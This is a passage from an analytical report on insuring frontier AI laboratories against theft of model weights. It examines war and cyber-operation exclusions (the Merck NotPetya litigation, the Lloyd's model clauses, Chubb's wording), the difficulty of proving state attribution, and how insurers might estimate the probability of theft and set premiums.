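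The insurers conceded that "warlike" might not describe the NotPetya attack, but argued that "hostile" covered any government act that showed ill will or a desire to harm. A New Jersey trial court rejected this in December 2021, and the Appellate Division agreed in May 2023 that the exclusion required military action. Earlier courts had applied similar wording only to losses clearly linked to fighting. They let insurers deny a claim for a milk plant near Saigon that burned down after an aircraft dropped a flare during military operations, but not a claim for an airliner that hijackers had blown up. Neither New Jersey court decided whether Russia was responsible for NotPetya, because the exclusion did not apply regardless of who launched it.

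Merck settled with the remaining insurers in January 2024, shortly before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case. The food company Mondelez had sued its insurer, Zurich, in Illinois over more than $100 million of NotPetya losses, in a dispute involving a similar exclusion, but settled in 2022 before any court had ruled on the clause. Neither company disclosed its terms. Because both cases settled, the Appellate Division's opinion is the highest court ruling in either dispute.

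That opinion would help a laboratory whose older property or liability policy contains the same words, but it would not settle the matter. The judges described such exclusions as covering acts connected to war or "a military action or objective". An insurer could argue that an army stealing a model to plan operations or find weaknesses in enemy software has a military objective, whereas the NotPetya attackers targeted a supplier of accounting software. The laboratory would answer that it is a commercial company and nobody used force against it. The case matters less for cyber policies, because the newer exclusions in them name state hacking directly. Kennedys, a law firm that criticizes the ruling in *What is Hostile or Warlike?*, also notes that the lawsuit did not involve cyber insurance.

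### The Lloyd's clauses

Most of the newer wording comes from Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where groups of investors, called syndicates, insure unusual or very large risks. In August 2022, Lloyd's issued Market Bulletin Y5381, which required every standalone cyber policy from 31 March 2023 to include an exclusion for state-backed cyberattacks unless Lloyd's agreed otherwise (Clifford Chance, 2023, *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion*). Outside war, the exclusion has to cover only attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security. The policy also has to set out how the parties will decide whether a state was responsible.

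The Lloyd's Market Association (LMA), which represents the firms that run the syndicates, drafts model clauses that meet these rules. It published its first four in November 2021, eleven days before the trial court ruled for Merck. In January 2023 it replaced them with revised clauses, each in an A and a B version. According to the LMA's bulletin *Cyber War & Cyber Operation Clauses Updated* (2023), the only difference is that the A version deals with attribution, meaning how to decide whether a state carried out the attack. To use a B version, a syndicate must show Lloyd's that it has dealt with attribution elsewhere or does not need to.

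These are still the current model clauses. The LMA's *Cyber Clauses* (2026), a list dated March, contains both the 2021 originals and the 2023 A versions, and the LMA announced no new cyber war clause in its bulletins between May and August 2026.

All four clauses exclude war and any state cyber operation that forms part of a war or the immediate preparation for one, but they treat peacetime state operations differently. *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 1* (2023) is the strictest and excludes them all. *War Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 2* and *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 3* both exclude an operation that makes a country an "impacted state", one whose functioning, security or defence has suffered a "major detrimental impact". No. 2 also sets a separate cap on what the insurer pays for any other state operation. *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4* uses the same test as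 No. 3 but restores cover for affected computers outside the impacted state.

| Model clause | Peacetime state operations it excludes | A state copies a laboratory's weights |
|---|---|---|
| No. 1 (LMA5564A) | All | No cover |
| No. 2 (LMA5565A) | Those that create an impacted state | Cover up to the cap, and none if the parties leave the cap blank |
| No. 3 (LMA5566A) | Those that create an impacted state | Cover, unless the theft does major harm to a state |
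| No. 4 (LMA5567A) | Those that create an impacted state, except for effects on computers outside it | As No. 3, with cover remaining for computers outside the harmed state |

Insurers can also write their own clauses and ask the LMA to check that they comply. Lloyd's sorts the clauses into numbered types, which Rachel Turk, its chief underwriting officer, sets out in *State backed cyber attack wordings* (2024). The LMA's table of approved wordings, *Cyber War Clauses* (2025), lists most approved clauses, including exclusions from Beazley, AIG and Zurich, under the same type as No. 4. The strictest type contains only the two versions of No. 1. The table doesn't show how often each clause appears in policies, but it suggests that a laboratory could find something better than a blanket exclusion.

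### Does copying count as a cyber operation?

The answer changed in 2023. The LMA's original *War, Cyber War and Cyber Operation Exclusion No. 4*, from November 2021, defined a cyber operation as a state's use of a computer to "disrupt, deny, degrade, manipulate or destroy information". A spy who copies the weights and leaves the originals untouched does none of these things. The intruder might alter a log or a user account while breaking in, and an insurer could call that manipulating information. But the definition depends on the state's purpose in using the computer, which in a theft is to copy. American courts read exclusions narrowly, so the laboratory should win that argument.

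The 2023 versions add "copy" and "remove" to the list, so espionage counts as a cyber operation, just as sabotage does. However, the *War and Cyber Operation Exclusion* (2023) from Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, still omits copying. If the same intelligence service stole the same files from two laboratories, an exclusion could therefore apply to one laboratory's claim and not the other's, even though the two exclusions have almost identical titles.

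The wording matters less for model compromise. A state that plants a backdoor in the weights manipulates information, and one that sabotages the model degrades or destroys it. Both acts meet every version of the definition.

### Could the theft of a model harm a state badly enough?

Once copying counts, a laboratory insured under No. 1 loses its claim if the insurer can prove that a state was responsible. Under the other three clauses, the insurer must also show a link to war or an impacted state.

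The war limb requires armed conflict involving physical force, so it does not apply to ordinary spying between countries at peace. But the laboratory's own country need not be at war. If a state at war with its neighbour stole an American model to choose targets, the insurer could argue that the theft was part of that war. It could make a similar argument about a theft a few weeks before an invasion, because the 2023 clauses also exclude operations in "immediate preparation for a war".

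A country can become an impacted state through damage to its functioning or to its security or defence. Damage to its functioning counts only if it comes from disruption to an essential service, such as banking, health care or utilities. Copying a model's weights does not disrupt such a service, but a compromise might if hospitals or banks depended on the model and a state switched it off or corrupted its answers.

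The insurer's better argument concerns security and defence. It could say that a rival army or intelligence service now has one of the most capable models in existence, and that the country that built it has lost an advantage it relied on. If the model is good at finding flaws in software, the theft also puts that country's networks at risk. If the laboratory had told its government that its models were vital to national security, the insurer could use that statement as evidence.

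The laboratory has three replies. First, the clause requires that the operation "has had" a major detrimental impact, so possible future harm is not enough. Second, the clause leaves "major detrimental impact" undefined, and courts resolve doubts about an exclusion in the policyholder's favour. Third, states routinely steal military and industrial secrets from one another without anyone regarding the victim's defence as seriously impaired. These replies seem strong enough for most thefts. They would be weaker if the government publicly described the loss as grave, or if its military was already using the stolen model.

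The exclusion is more likely to apply if the thief uses the model. Suppose a year after the theft, the state uses its copy to shut down American hospitals, and patients' families sue the laboratory for guarding the weights badly. The United States would then be an impacted state. The laboratory could argue that the attack on the hospitals was a separate operation from the theft, but that would hardly help, because its liability arises from both and the exclusion applies if either one qualifies. The laboratory would have a better argument if the state had passed the model to terrorists who used it to make a weapon. The insurer would then have to show that the harm arose from the state's original copying of the model, even though it came about through a crime that the state may not have wanted.

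The impact test therefore tends to leave the laboratory's response costs covered but remove its liability cover when the harm to outsiders is greatest. An insurer that had already paid those costs might also ask for the money back after the hospital attack, because the exclusion applies to any loss arising from an operation that creates an impacted state and sets no deadline for the impact.

The exception in No. 4 preserves cover for the effects of an operation on systems outside the impacted state that are used by "the insured or its third party service providers". If a state copied an American laboratory's weights from a data centre in Norway and the United States was the country harmed, the laboratory could still claim under No. 4 but not under No. 3. A laboratory with copies in several countries would have to establish which one the thief took.

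Some insurers have written an exception that suits weight theft much better than the one for computers abroad, so a laboratory negotiating its cover would gain more from it. Under a 2024 endorsement from Houston Casualty Company, an attack "solely impacting the Insured" cannot create an impacted state. The LMA's table lists similar wording in three AIG clauses and one from Zurich. A theft from a single laboratory with no later misuse would fall within this exception, however much the model mattered to national defence. A campaign against several laboratories, or a theft that led to attacks on others, might not.

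### How Chubb draws the line

The war exclusion in Chubb's 2022 British cyber policy depends on how governments respond to an attack rather than how much harm it does. It applies to malicious or unauthorized access by a state or a "state-sponsored actor or group" if one of these events follows: a government orders the use of force against another state and cites the attack as a reason; NATO or a similar alliance uses force; the United Nations Security Council authorizes force or economic sanctions; or a government formally declares war.

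Chubb's definition of unauthorized access clearly includes breaking in to copy weights, so the laboratory could not avoid the exclusion by arguing that the theft was espionage rather than sabotage. But the exclusion also depends on a list of events, and governments do not normally respond to stolen secrets with anything on that list. They expel diplomats, bring criminal charges or impose their own sanctions rather than go to war. American sanctions would not count without a Security Council resolution, and China and Russia can each veto a resolution against themselves. Under this wording, the theft of weights by a major power in peacetime would almost always remain covered.

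The exception would be a theft that became part of a larger confrontation. Chubb's clause applies if a government cites the intrusion as a reason for using force, so one mention among many grievances could be enough, even if the government would have used force anyway. The policy would then exclude the laboratory's response costs because of a decision politicians made months after the theft.

Chubb is not a Lloyd's syndicate, but its wording also meets the Lloyd's rules. The LMA's table lists it under a type of clause that, according to Turk's bulletin, replaces the impact test with tests of whether a state responded with force and whether the attack damaged infrastructure on a large scale. Chubb deals with infrastructure in a separate exclusion for failures and outages, which copying a file would not cause. Since syndicates may also use Chubb's clause, the policy's wording matters more to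 a laboratory than whether its insurer belongs to Lloyd's.

### Who has to prove that a state did it?

Courts generally require an insurer to prove that an exclusion applies, and the LMA's 2023 clauses don't change that. Under the clauses, both sides must consider "objectively reasonable evidence" that is available to them, which may include an official statement by the government of the country where the affected computers are. The clauses don't specify how convincing the evidence must be. In an American civil case, the insurer would usually have to show that the exclusion more likely than not applies.

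The 2021 clause had more detailed rules, some of them harsh on policyholders. The main factor in deciding whether a state was responsible was the view of the government where the computers were located. Until that government decided, the insurer could rely on a reasonable inference, and "no loss shall be paid" during that period. A laboratory with a $50 million response bill would have had to finance the investigation itself while it waited. If the government took unreasonably long or gave no answer, the insurer had to prove state responsibility from other evidence. Munich Re's clause has a similar sequence but uses the view of the impacted state's government, and it does not expressly suspend payment.

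Governments are likely to stay silent after a theft of weights. An intelligence agency may know who took them but refuse to say, because an accusation could reveal how it found out. Under the 2023 clauses, this silence usually favours the laboratory, though it does not decide whether the exclusion applies. The insurer would have to rely on private investigators, as Merck's insurers relied on Kroll. Merck disputed Kroll's conclusion and the courts never ruled on it, so insurers do not know whether such a report would satisfy a judge.

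Governments might also contradict one another. The United States might blame China, China would deny it, and an ally might say the evidence pointed to criminals. The 2021 clause would give most weight to the US government's statement if the servers were in the United States. The 2023 clause doesn't rank the sources, so a court would weigh each government's statement together with the technical evidence. A court might give less weight than the press does to an accusation without published evidence.

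The B versions contain no attribution rules, so the insurer bears the ordinary burden of proof, with no contract term to make attribution easier to establish. On this point at least, a laboratory offered the 2021 wording would do better with either of the 2023 versions.

### Spies, contractors, criminals and insiders

The insurer also has to prove that the theft involved the use of a computer "by, at the direction of, or under the control of a state", as the 2023 clauses require. The thief's link to the state when they copied the weights therefore matters more than where the weights end up.

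An intelligence officer who breaks into the laboratory's network from abroad is the simplest case. It makes no difference if a spy instead enters the building and copies the files onto a drive, because the spy still uses a computer.

Contractors are harder to classify. If an intelligence service hires a hacking company and names the target, the company acts at the state's direction. Other contractors break into promising companies on their own initiative and look for a buyer afterwards. Regular payments from an agency would suggest control, but past sales to it might not. The insurer would need evidence about the particular operation, such as instructions or payments from before it began, which a forensic report on the laboratory's servers is unlikely to contain.

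A criminal who steals the weights and later sells them to a state is probably outside the 2023 exclusion, because the state did not direct the theft. The exclusion would probably apply if the state had ordered the weights beforehand. Chubb's reference to a "state-sponsored actor or group" is broader, because an insurer could apply it to a gang that a government pays and shelters, even when the gang is working for itself. The broader wording makes little difference to the laboratory, because Chubb's exclusion still applies only if one of its listed events follows.

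Theft by an insider may or may not be a state operation. It is one if a foreign intelligence service recruited the engineer and the engineer copied the weights on its instructions. It is not if the engineer took the weights to start a company abroad, even if the foreign government later funds that company. An engineer who steals the weights first and then offers them to an embassy is in the same position as the criminal. Recruitment usually happens in secret, so the insurer may be unable to tell these engineers apart unless prosecutors bring a case.

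The laboratory's own government could also copy the model. According to the LMA's bulletin, Nos. 2 to 4 are not meant to exclude a state's peacetime operation that harms another part of the same state. No. 1 has no such limit, and its definition would include domestic agencies. Chubb separately excludes data that a public authority seizes or confiscates, though it is debatable whether secretly copying a file counts as seizing it.

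### Why insurers want these exclusions, and why customers object

Insurers most fear an attack that hits many customers at once. The Insurance Journal opinion article *Whither War and Cyber Operation Exclusions?* (2023) argues that this danger is greater in cyber insurance than in any other kind, and that the older war exclusions left gaps and uncertainties when applied to state hacking. Turk's bulletin adds that states may attack to disrupt other states, so their operations may be designed to cause widespread failures. In the NotPetya attack, for example, a single compromised update damaged companies in dozens of countries.

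This reasoning applies poorly to weight theft. A thief who copies one laboratory's model causes a claim under one coverage tower, and other policyholders are unaffected. Turk accepts that not all state-backed attacks pose a systemic risk. The fear of simultaneous losses can justify excluding attacks that cripple a country, but it gives an insurer little reason to use No. 1 against a laboratory whose model was quietly copied. According to Insurance Insider US, Mike Kessler, Chubb's global head of cyber, has said that the argument about war distracts insurers from systemic risk more generally.

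The difficulty of evaluating the risk could also justify a blanket exclusion. The New Jersey judges quoted an earlier decision that explained war exclusions as protection for insurers where "it is impossible to evaluate the risks". An insurer might say the same of attacks by foreign intelligence services, because it cannot know their plans and no laboratory can yet stop their best operations. That is a reason to be cautious about selling the cover at all, whether or not the loss would be widespread.

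Policyholders worry mostly that the exclusions will be too broad. The law firm Mishcon de Reya warns that insurers may add broadly worded exclusions that remove cover for any cyberattack involving a state. The broker Marsh, in *Moving towards clarity*, describes negotiating with the LMA and Munich Re so that exclusions would not inadvertently apply to attacks unrelated to war. Both firms have clients who want more cover, so they have reason to stress this risk, but No. 1 shows that the concern is real.

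Customers also complain of uncertainty. Simmons & Simmons, another law firm, observes in *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* that insurers have adopted many different versions of the war exclusion since Lloyd's announced its rules. A large company that buys layers of coverage from several insurers can end up with several of these versions, and its insurers may disagree about whether the same theft is excluded.

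### What the exclusions do to the running example

Suppose that states account for 80% of the hypothetical laboratory's 2% yearly risk of theft. The yearly chance of theft is then 1.6% by a state and 0.4% by anyone else. Without a war exclusion, the insurers would expect to pay $62.5 million for each theft, including $50 million in response costs.

If every policy contains clause No. 1 and the insurers can always prove that a state was responsible, they pay only for thefts by non-state actors. The expected payment then falls from $1.25 million a year to $250,000 (0.4% × $62.5 million). Other clauses or weaker evidence give very different results.

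| Assumption about the exclusion | Expected yearly payment |
|---|---|
| Chubb's wording, and no listed government response follows | $1.25 million |
| Nos. 3 or 4, and a state theft meets the impact test only if the $100 billion harm follows | $1.05 million |
| No. 1, but insurers can prove state involvement in only half of state thefts | $750,000 |
| No. 2, with a $10 million cap on state operations | $410,000 |
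| No. 1, and insurers can always prove state involvement | $250,000 |

The impact test lowers the expected payment by only $200,000, because it leaves the response costs covered. If the insurers could also recover those costs after the external harm occurred, the figure would be $1.01 million. But the test makes a large difference to the people harmed in the 0.08% of years in which a state theft leads to the $100 billion harm, because the insurers then pay nothing towards the laboratory's liability instead of $250 million.

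The order of the policies in the tower matters too. In *Insurance in a time of cyber war* (2022), the Australian law firm Allens considers it highly likely that Lloyd's insurers will provide some of the upper layers in large companies' programmes. If the laboratory's bottom $50 million policy used Chubb's wording and the five above it used No. 1, the bottom policy would still pay the response bill after a state theft. The expected payment would again be $1.05 million, so a laboratory that can negotiate the war exclusion in only one policy should choose the lowest.

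## Can insurers estimate the probability of theft and set a price?

The hypothetical laboratory would recover little after a theft under the wording that insurers publish. Suppose its insurers instead agreed to pay the full $300 million whenever someone stole the weights, regardless of who the thief was or how much the theft cost. At a 2% yearly chance of theft, they would expect to pay $6 million a year. But the 2% is an assumption, and insurers would need their own estimate before selling such a policy.

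### What makes a risk insurable

Economists often judge whether a risk is insurable by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner introduced in 1982. *Insurability of Cyber Risk* (Biener, Eling and Wirfs, 2015) used them to assess cyber insurance. The first five criteria in the table concern losses, the next two the market, and the last two society.

| Criterion | What it requires | A policy paying $300 million on any theft |
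|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Chance losses, independent of one another, with a probability the insurer can estimate | Doubtful: the laboratory doesn't choose the theft, but nobody knows its probability |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case the insurer can survive | Met, because the limit caps it |
| Average loss | A moderate payment per event | Partly met: the payment is large, but six insurers share it |
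| Loss exposure | Enough losses each year to show a pattern | Not met: five such laboratories would average one theft in ten years |
| Information asymmetry | A customer who knows little that the insurer doesn't | Doubtful: the laboratory knows its own security far better |
| Premium | A price that covers the insurer's costs and that the customer will pay | Doubtful |
| Cover limits | A limit high enough to be useful | Weak: $300 million is 6% of the laboratory's own loss |
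| Public policy | Cover that doesn't encourage harmful conduct | Mostly met: the money goes to the laboratory, not the thief |
| Legal restrictions | Cover that the law allows | Met: insurers already cover data theft |

A fixed payment removes the need to value the stolen model. It also limits moral hazard, because the laboratory would still bear about 94% of its $5.05 billion loss and so would have good reason to guard the weights. Adverse selection is a more serious information problem than moral hazard.

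A risk can fail several of these criteria and still attract insurers. Biener and colleagues concluded that interrelated losses, missing data and severe information asymmetries were hindering a sustainable cyber insurance market. They put yearly premiums at $1.3 billion in the United States, then the most developed market. By 2024, worldwide premiums had reached nearly $15 billion, according to the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) from the NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators. Insurers built that market partly by limiting what they covered. Trout attributes their profits to careful exclusions and low caps on catastrophic losses, as well as accurate pricing.

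### From expected loss to premium

In simplified form, an insurer calculates a price as follows:

**Premium = expected loss + expenses + charge for capital and uncertainty**

Here the expected loss is the $6 million a year. Expenses include the broker's commission, inspections and claims handling. The capital charge covers the return that investors want for putting their money at risk in the insurers' reserves. The insurers need those reserves because they may have to pay $300 million in a year when they have collected only a small fraction of that from this customer.

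Suppose the insurers hold $100 million of capital against the policy and rely on the rest of their business for the other $200 million. If investors want an extra 10% a year on that capital, that adds $10 million to the premium. With $2 million of expenses and a $6 million expected loss, the premium comes to $18 million. If the insurers held $220 million instead, the premium would be $30 million. In both cases, the capital costs more than the expected loss.

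Uncertainty about the probability raises the price further. Suppose an insurer gives equal weight to estimates of 0.2%, 2% and 10%. Their average is about 4.1%, so the expected loss is $12.2 million, about twice the figure at 2%. The high estimate raises the average by more than the low one reduces it, so this happens even if the insurer isn't unusually cautious. Many insurers then add a margin because they distrust the estimates.

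Trout explains that competition can instead lead insurers entering a new market to charge too little, so that they can win customers and collect claims data before their rivals do. This works when early losses are small, but it is a poor way to learn about a risk where the first claim could be $300 million. He finds that insurers usually leave such markets.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed formula for businesses that use AI agents. It multiplies the probability of an incident by its severity and by how much the customer uses AI. It then adjusts for the system's design, the industry and the risk of simultaneous losses, and divides the result by one minus the profit margin. A $6 million expected loss with no adjustments and a 20% margin would give a premium of $7.5 million. The formula suits frequent errors that rise with use, such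 as a chatbot's false statements. But weight theft has no comparable unit of use, and to cover a rare $300 million payment, an insurer would have to charge much more for holding capital than an ordinary profit margin provides.

### When no price suits both sides

People call a risk uninsurable either when insurers cannot work out a price or when nobody will pay the price they set. Leung and colleagues' shorter version of Berliner's list has a separate condition for each. An insurer must be able to assess the probability and severity of a loss, and the premium must be acceptable to both sides.

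Suppose the laboratory thinks its yearly chance of theft is 1%. It expects to recover $3 million a year on average and would pay another $3 million for certainty and for the insurers' help with security, so it would pay at most $6 million. If the insurers need $18 million, there will be no sale, even though both sides have put a price on the risk.

Better information could close that gap if the insurers learned that the laboratory is safer than they feared, or if the laboratory learned that it had been too optimistic. A wealthy laboratory would still have little reason to pay three times its expected recovery, because its owners could absorb a $300 million loss. A smaller developer might pay more if the same loss would bankrupt it.

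### Estimating the chance of a theft

No public record shows an insurer paying for the theft of a frontier model's weights. RAND counted one or two leaks, which are too few to estimate a yearly rate. Trout and colleagues observe that public databases of AI incidents rarely give exact costs, so these databases don't supply the missing loss data either.

There are so few frontier laboratories that insurers will struggle to collect enough data to estimate the chance of theft. American insurers have roughly 4.7 million cyber policies in force, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth*. But the average premium for a primary cyber policy is only $2,287, so most of those customers are probably small businesses, whose claims are little help in estimating the risk to a frontier laboratory. Even if five laboratories faced the same constant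 chance of theft, independently of one another, ten years without a theft at any of them would give insurers only 50 laboratory-years of data.

| Yearly chance of theft at each laboratory | Chance that all five go ten years without one |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 90% |
| 2% | 36% |
| 10% | 0.5% |

Ten years without a theft would be strong evidence against the 10% estimate. It would be much less useful for distinguishing 0.2% from 2%, although the expected loss under the policy is ten times as high at 2%. To conclude with 95% confidence that a laboratory's annual chance of theft is below 2%, insurers would need about 149 laboratory-years without a theft, or 30 years for five laboratories. Even that assumes that someone detects every theft, and undetected thefts would make the risk look lower than it is.

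An insurer can instead build an estimate from the causes of a theft. It might assume four serious attempts a year, each with a 0.5% chance of success, which gives a yearly chance of theft of about 2%. If each assumption could be three times too high or too low, the yearly chance could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 17%. RAND's estimate of how many OC4 operations the leading cyber powers can mount doesn't show how many would be attempts to steal a model, because it covers all their targets.

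Penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break into a company's systems, can improve estimates of how likely an attack is to succeed. Trout and colleagues recommend adversarial tests of AI systems as a partial substitute for claims data, partly because the results describe the present system rather than past ones. A laboratory could test its own security in the same way. However, a test by ten specialists over several months resembles an OC3 attack, so it would reveal much less about an OC5 operation by a leading state.

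Attackers also adapt to defences, unlike storms and earthquakes. A thief who finds one route closed can try another, such as bribing an employee, or move on to a less secure laboratory. Each laboratory's risk therefore depends partly on how well its competitors protect themselves. An insurer's estimate based on last year's attacks may reflect methods that thieves have already abandoned.

The pace of change creates a further problem for policies that last a year. Tracey-Lee Kus of the broker Aon told a conference that the gap between discovering and exploiting a software flaw had fallen "from months to minutes" and that past claims frequency was no longer a sufficient guide (Insurance Times, 2026). A report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re cites a longer average of roughly 10 hours from disclosure of a flaw to its exploitation in 2026, down from more than two years in 2018, according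 to *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (Risk & Insurance, 2026).

The laboratory's models change during the year too. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI agents can complete is doubling about every four months. At that rate, a laboratory could end the policy year with a model that handles tasks eight times as long as the one it started with, and thieves would probably want the newer weights more. Better security might offset the added risk. An insurer could deal with both changes by selling shorter policies or reviewing the price whenever the laboratory trains a major new model.

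### Heavy-tailed losses

Losses are heavy-tailed when rare, extreme events account for a large share of the total. The average loss then depends on events that may not appear in the records. Car damage is different because no single crash costs as much as thousands of others combined, so an insurer with a million drivers can predict next year's claims from last year's.

The hypothetical laboratory's losses are an extreme case. Over 1,000 years at the assumed rates, it would suffer about 20 thefts, which would cost the laboratory itself $101 billion in total. One of them would also lead to the $100 billion of external harm. Someone who studied only 50 of those years might well find one theft and no external harm, and would estimate the average yearly loss at $101 million instead of $201 million.

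Evidence on cyber losses is limited, but it also points to a few very large events. Biener and colleagues searched a database of 22,075 publicly reported operational losses from 1971 to 2009 and identified 994 as cyber losses. These differed statistically from the other losses, but the data exclude reputational harm and end long before the first frontier models. They also cite a study of insured data breaches from 2010 to 2012, in which claims ran from $2,500 to $20 million and the average payment was $1 million. Merck put its losses from the 2017 NotPetya attack at about $1.4 billion, 70 times the largest of those claims. Merck's loss came from disabled computers rather than stolen personal data, so the two are not strictly comparable, but an insurer that had treated $20 million as the worst case for a cyberattack would have greatly underestimated the possible loss.

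In Chubb's claims data to the end of 2025, average claim size held steady for small and medium-sized businesses but rose sharply for large customers, according to Insurance Journal's *Chubb: Cyber Claim Severity Nearly Doubled for Large Businesses* (2026). An insurer that based a frontier laboratory's premium on the average cyber customer would therefore probably charge too little.

Heavy-tailed losses make cover more expensive, even when the expected loss stays the same, because insurers need more capital to survive a bad year. Trout and colleagues argue that in extreme cases selling more policies leaves an insurer worse off, because each policy adds more catastrophic risk than its premium can cover. They base this on insurance theory, not on measured losses from AI agents.

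A policy limit caps the insurer's loss. The $300 million policy pays the same amount whether the theft causes $5 billion or $100 billion of harm, so its price depends on the chance of theft, not on what the thief does later. The laboratory and outsiders bear the rest of the loss. The payment would still be 50 times the insurer's expected yearly loss, which is why the capital charge is so large.

### What underwriters cannot inspect

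Underwriters, the staff who decide whether to insure a customer and on what terms, may not be able to examine the models that thieves would want. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to its Mythos model because the model can find and exploit software flaws. According to Risk & Insurance's summary of a Gallagher Re report, Gallagher Re questions how insurers can price models that independent evaluators cannot test. It also warns that standard benchmarks are "not designed to predict real-world loss", and that top scores on some are now too close together to distinguish safer customers from riskier ones. It argues that insurers without better evidence usually raise premiums, narrow the cover or do both.

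These objections apply mainly to insurance against what a model does for its users. A model's error rate does not affect whether someone can steal it, but its abilities matter because a model that is good at hacking is more attractive to thieves and more dangerous in their hands. Underwriters have some evidence about those abilities. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Mythos and found that it performed strongly on offensive cyber tasks.

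An underwriter pricing a theft policy would learn more from the laboratory's security than from its model. The underwriter would ask how many employees can reach the weights, how much data can leave the network unnoticed and how far penetration testers got. A laboratory may hesitate to share such details, since a thief who broke into the insurer could use them. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to offer lower premiums to customers who allow deeper testing, but accept that this access creates security risks of its own. Questionnaires are safer for the laboratory but less reliable, because customers often answer them incorrectly, by mistake or on purpose.

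### Insurers' record with unfamiliar catastrophes

Trout is more optimistic. In an appendix on cyber, nuclear, pandemic and terrorism insurance, he argues that insurers price a risk fairly well once they recognise it, even with little data. He thinks their ruinous mistakes come from risks they never considered.

Trout relies mainly on loss ratios, which measure claims as a percentage of premiums. Insurers typically aim for 40% to 60%. He treats a ratio above 90% as a sign that insurers charged too little or had unexpectedly high claims, and one below 40% as a sign that they may have charged too much. In 2017, the year of NotPetya and the WannaCry ransomware attack, the cyber insurance loss ratio was 32.4%, lower than in earlier years. The two attacks caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet premiums stayed stable until 2019. Loss ratios rose steeply in 2020 and 2021, when criminals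 exploited the shift to remote work, then fell again after insurers raised prices.

The 2017 figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because Merck claimed under its property policies and a loss ratio for cyber insurance would not include its loss. Leung and colleagues trace the idea of "silent cyber", or cover for cyber losses under policies that do not mention them, to the aftermath of the same attack. Cyber insurers may have had a good year partly because the claims went to property insurers. A ratio of 32.4% is also below Trout's own 40% threshold, which suggests that cyber insurers overcharged that year.

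Competition can move cyber insurance prices away from insurers' experience of claims, even in a market with millions of policies. The rating agency AM Best calculated that the American cyber loss ratio rose 4.3 percentage points to 53.0% in 2025, its second yearly increase. Surplus lines insurers, which cover unusual or hard-to-place risks, had a ratio of 55.9%, Risk & Insurance reports. Prices nevertheless fell in early 2026 for the eighth quarter in a row, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). AM Best's Christopher Graham told Reinsurance News that insurers had raised prices immediately after the earlier ransomware surge, but that the price decline was now accelerating.

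Loss ratios also vary widely around the industry average. Trout and colleagues found that the average loss ratios of the best and worst quartiles of the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups differed by 74 percentage points in 2020. In *US Cyber-Insurance Premium Growth Slows as Surplus Lines Expand*, AM Best's Fred Eslami points out that the official figures also omit many large companies that insure their cyber risk through captives, which are insurers they own. Those companies resemble a frontier laboratory more than the typical cyber customer does.

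Terrorism is Trout's clearest example of failure. Before September 2001, American insurers usually included it in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks that month caused $32.5 billion of insured losses, and insurers responded by excluding terrorism or charging far more for it. The price that Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid for each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Insurers had already known that terrorists attacked buildings, but they had failed to consider how large an attack could be. Trout himself notes that earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars without changing how American insurers behaved.

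Insurers' record in the Covid-19 pandemic was similarly mixed. Life insurers had modelled pandemics and held capital against them, and they coped fairly well. Insurers that covered business interruption lost heavily, partly because they had not foreseen long lockdowns and partly because of how they had worded their policies. Many had considered pandemics and believed their policies excluded them, but courts ruled otherwise.

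Trout's distinction therefore needs to be more precise, because almost any failure can look like an unrecognised risk afterwards. In his examples, insurers did best when they had modelled a specific cause of loss and limited what they would pay for it. Knowing that the cause existed was not enough. Steady profits don't prove that a price is right if the catastrophe has yet to happen. An insurer that charged for a 0.2% annual chance of theft when the true chance was 2% would have an 82% chance of going ten years without a claim. Nuclear insurance supports Trout better, because insurers' early estimates can be checked against later accident records.

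Theft of model weights is now a recognised risk, and a policy that named it and capped payouts at $300 million would avoid the worst of these mistakes. General liability policies that cover AI only because they don't exclude it are closer to terrorism insurance before 2001, because an insurer could owe money for deaths caused with a stolen model without ever having charged for that risk.

### What the $300 million policy might cost

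Trout reports, based on conversations with insurers, that a few might sell up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI liability cover for about 6% to 10% of the limit each year. At those rates, a $300 million policy would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. The next table compares those prices with the expected loss at different probabilities of theft.

| Yearly chance of theft | Expected loss | $18 million premium as a multiple | $30 million premium as a multiple |
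|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $0.6 million | 30 | 50 |
| 1% | $3 million | 6 | 10 |
| 2% | $6 million | 3 | 5 |
| 5% | $15 million | 1.2 | 2 |
| 10% | $30 million | 0.6 | 1 |

These prices are rough indications, not offers that a laboratory could accept. They are also for a different product, which would pay for catastrophic harm to outsiders from any covered cause. The policy considered here would pay the laboratory after any theft. Insurers might charge less for theft insurance because the payment is easier to define, or more because theft is more likely than catastrophe.

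Ordinary cyber insurance is far cheaper. Trout gives typical premiums of 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit, or $150,000 to $1.5 million for $300 million of cover, though large and complex risks can cost ten times as much. Under ordinary wording without a war exclusion, insurers would expect to pay $1.25 million a year for theft, which is within the typical range before counting any other claims. If every theft used up the whole limit, they would expect to pay $6 million, well above that range, so the laboratory could not expect them to add such cover at the usual price.

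Insurers could quote $18 million without believing that the chance of theft was 6%. They could reach that premium from a 2% estimate by adding $2 million for expenses and $10 million for capital, or from the 4.1% average by adding the same expenses and only $3.8 million for capital. At a true chance of 2%, the laboratory would pay $900 million in premiums over 50 years and receive $300 million on average. If it privately knew that its chance was 10%, the same policy would be a bargain, with an expected payment of $30 million a year for an $18 million premium.

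## Why might many losses arrive at once?

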